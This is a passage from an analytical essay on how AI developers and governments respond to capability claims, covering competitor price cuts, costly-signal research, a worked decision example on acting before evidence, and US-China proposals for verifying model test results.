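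The Chinese price cuts are the clearest case of a quick response. Customers could compare prices themselves and switch, so Alibaba had reason to respond whether or not it believed DeepSeek's claims about its model. In every row of the table, rivals responded to something customers could already use, and no outside evaluator's report seems to have prompted any of these decisions.

Companies also act on much weaker evidence when doing so costs them little. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour, and it could easily afford the computing.

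Sometimes a developer changes its release plans for reasons unrelated to a competitor's claims. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases in November 2026 because of a shortage of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. A rival that took the delay as a sign of weakness in Zhipu's next model would have misread it.

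### How officials read signals

Experiments in international politics suggest that officials respond to costly signals, though not all in the same way. In a 2018 study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, about 90 current and former members of Israel's parliament judged a foreign leader's resolve in an imagined dispute. Both public threats and military mobilisation made the leader seem more resolved. The politicians' judgments of how credible these signals were varied more with their views on foreign policy than with their military or political experience.

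Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun reported in 2020 that people tended to accept a costly gesture from another country when it matched what they already believed, and to discount it when it didn't.

Neither study concerned AI, and both dealt with signals of intention. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on claims about what an AI system can do. If the pattern holds for such claims, two officials could read the same CAISI report and disagree more than before, one treating it as a measurement and the other as propaganda. Evidence they could check themselves should make this less likely.

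In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Tests had consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up, often pointing to its electricity supply or its engineers. Qian concludes that perceived threat drives policy more than benchmarks do.

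That may be too hard on the officials. Benchmarks cover only models that testers can access, and rankings change quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But a more accurate estimate of the lead won't settle the argument if nobody can say how large a lead is enough.

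### Why governments don't wait for proof

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a rival has a dangerous new cyber tool. Strengthening its networks costs 10, and being caught unprepared costs 100. It should act whenever the probability is above 0.1, so it should act now.

A strong lab passes a test like the one described earlier 95% of the time, and a weak lab 10%. A pass would raise the probability that the tool exists to 0.8, and a failure would lower it to 0.02. Only a failure would change the decision. If the test were free and instant, it would still be worth having, because it would cut the government's expected loss from 10 to about 5. But waiting for it is a mistake if, supposing the tool exists, the attack has more than about a one in five chance of coming first.

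Expensive measures need stronger evidence. If the response cost 60, for example because it meant banning a product that many companies rely on, the government should act only if the probability were above 0.6, and the test result would decide whether it acted. The EU's powers roughly follow this pattern. The Commission can send questions on the basis of a newspaper report, but it would need much more evidence to justify a recall.

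Governments may also know things that the public doesn't, from intelligence agencies, private briefings or confidential tests. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may have seen good evidence for this, but outsiders can't tell, and a government can also hint at secret evidence to win support for a policy it has already chosen. Virkkunen's experience shows that officials sometimes know less than people assume.

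### Checks between states

China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carries the Chinese announcement. Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At the summit, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

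| Proposal | What one state could check about the other | Does it cover capability claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Nothing directly, though it could ask whether an attack was deliberate | No |
| Exchange of testing practices | How the other side tests | Only the methods |
| Humans in military decisions | Nothing so far | No |
| Joint guardrails | Unknown | Unknown |
| Confidential tests on secure hardware, as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief | A hidden model's result on an agreed test | Yes |

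Only the last would let a state verify a score, and it is the furthest from use. No government has announced such a test with a rival, and the UN board's doubts about confidentiality still apply.

The two governments could turn their exchange of testing practices into a real check with little effort by starting with open-weight models. CAISI and CAICT could each download GLM-5.2 and run the same public tests with the same settings. Neither would reveal a secret about any model, and a disagreement in results would expose a difference in method or a biased tester. Each could then write 100 new tasks, publish a hash of them before the test, and release the tasks afterwards for the other side to rerun. That would deal with the main objection to PortBench.

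UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 is a precedent for governments testing models together, though the UK and US are allies. Even if two governments learned to trust each other's results on open models, they could not check a closed model such as Mythos Preview unless they agreed on hardware that both trust or the developer proved its score cryptographically.
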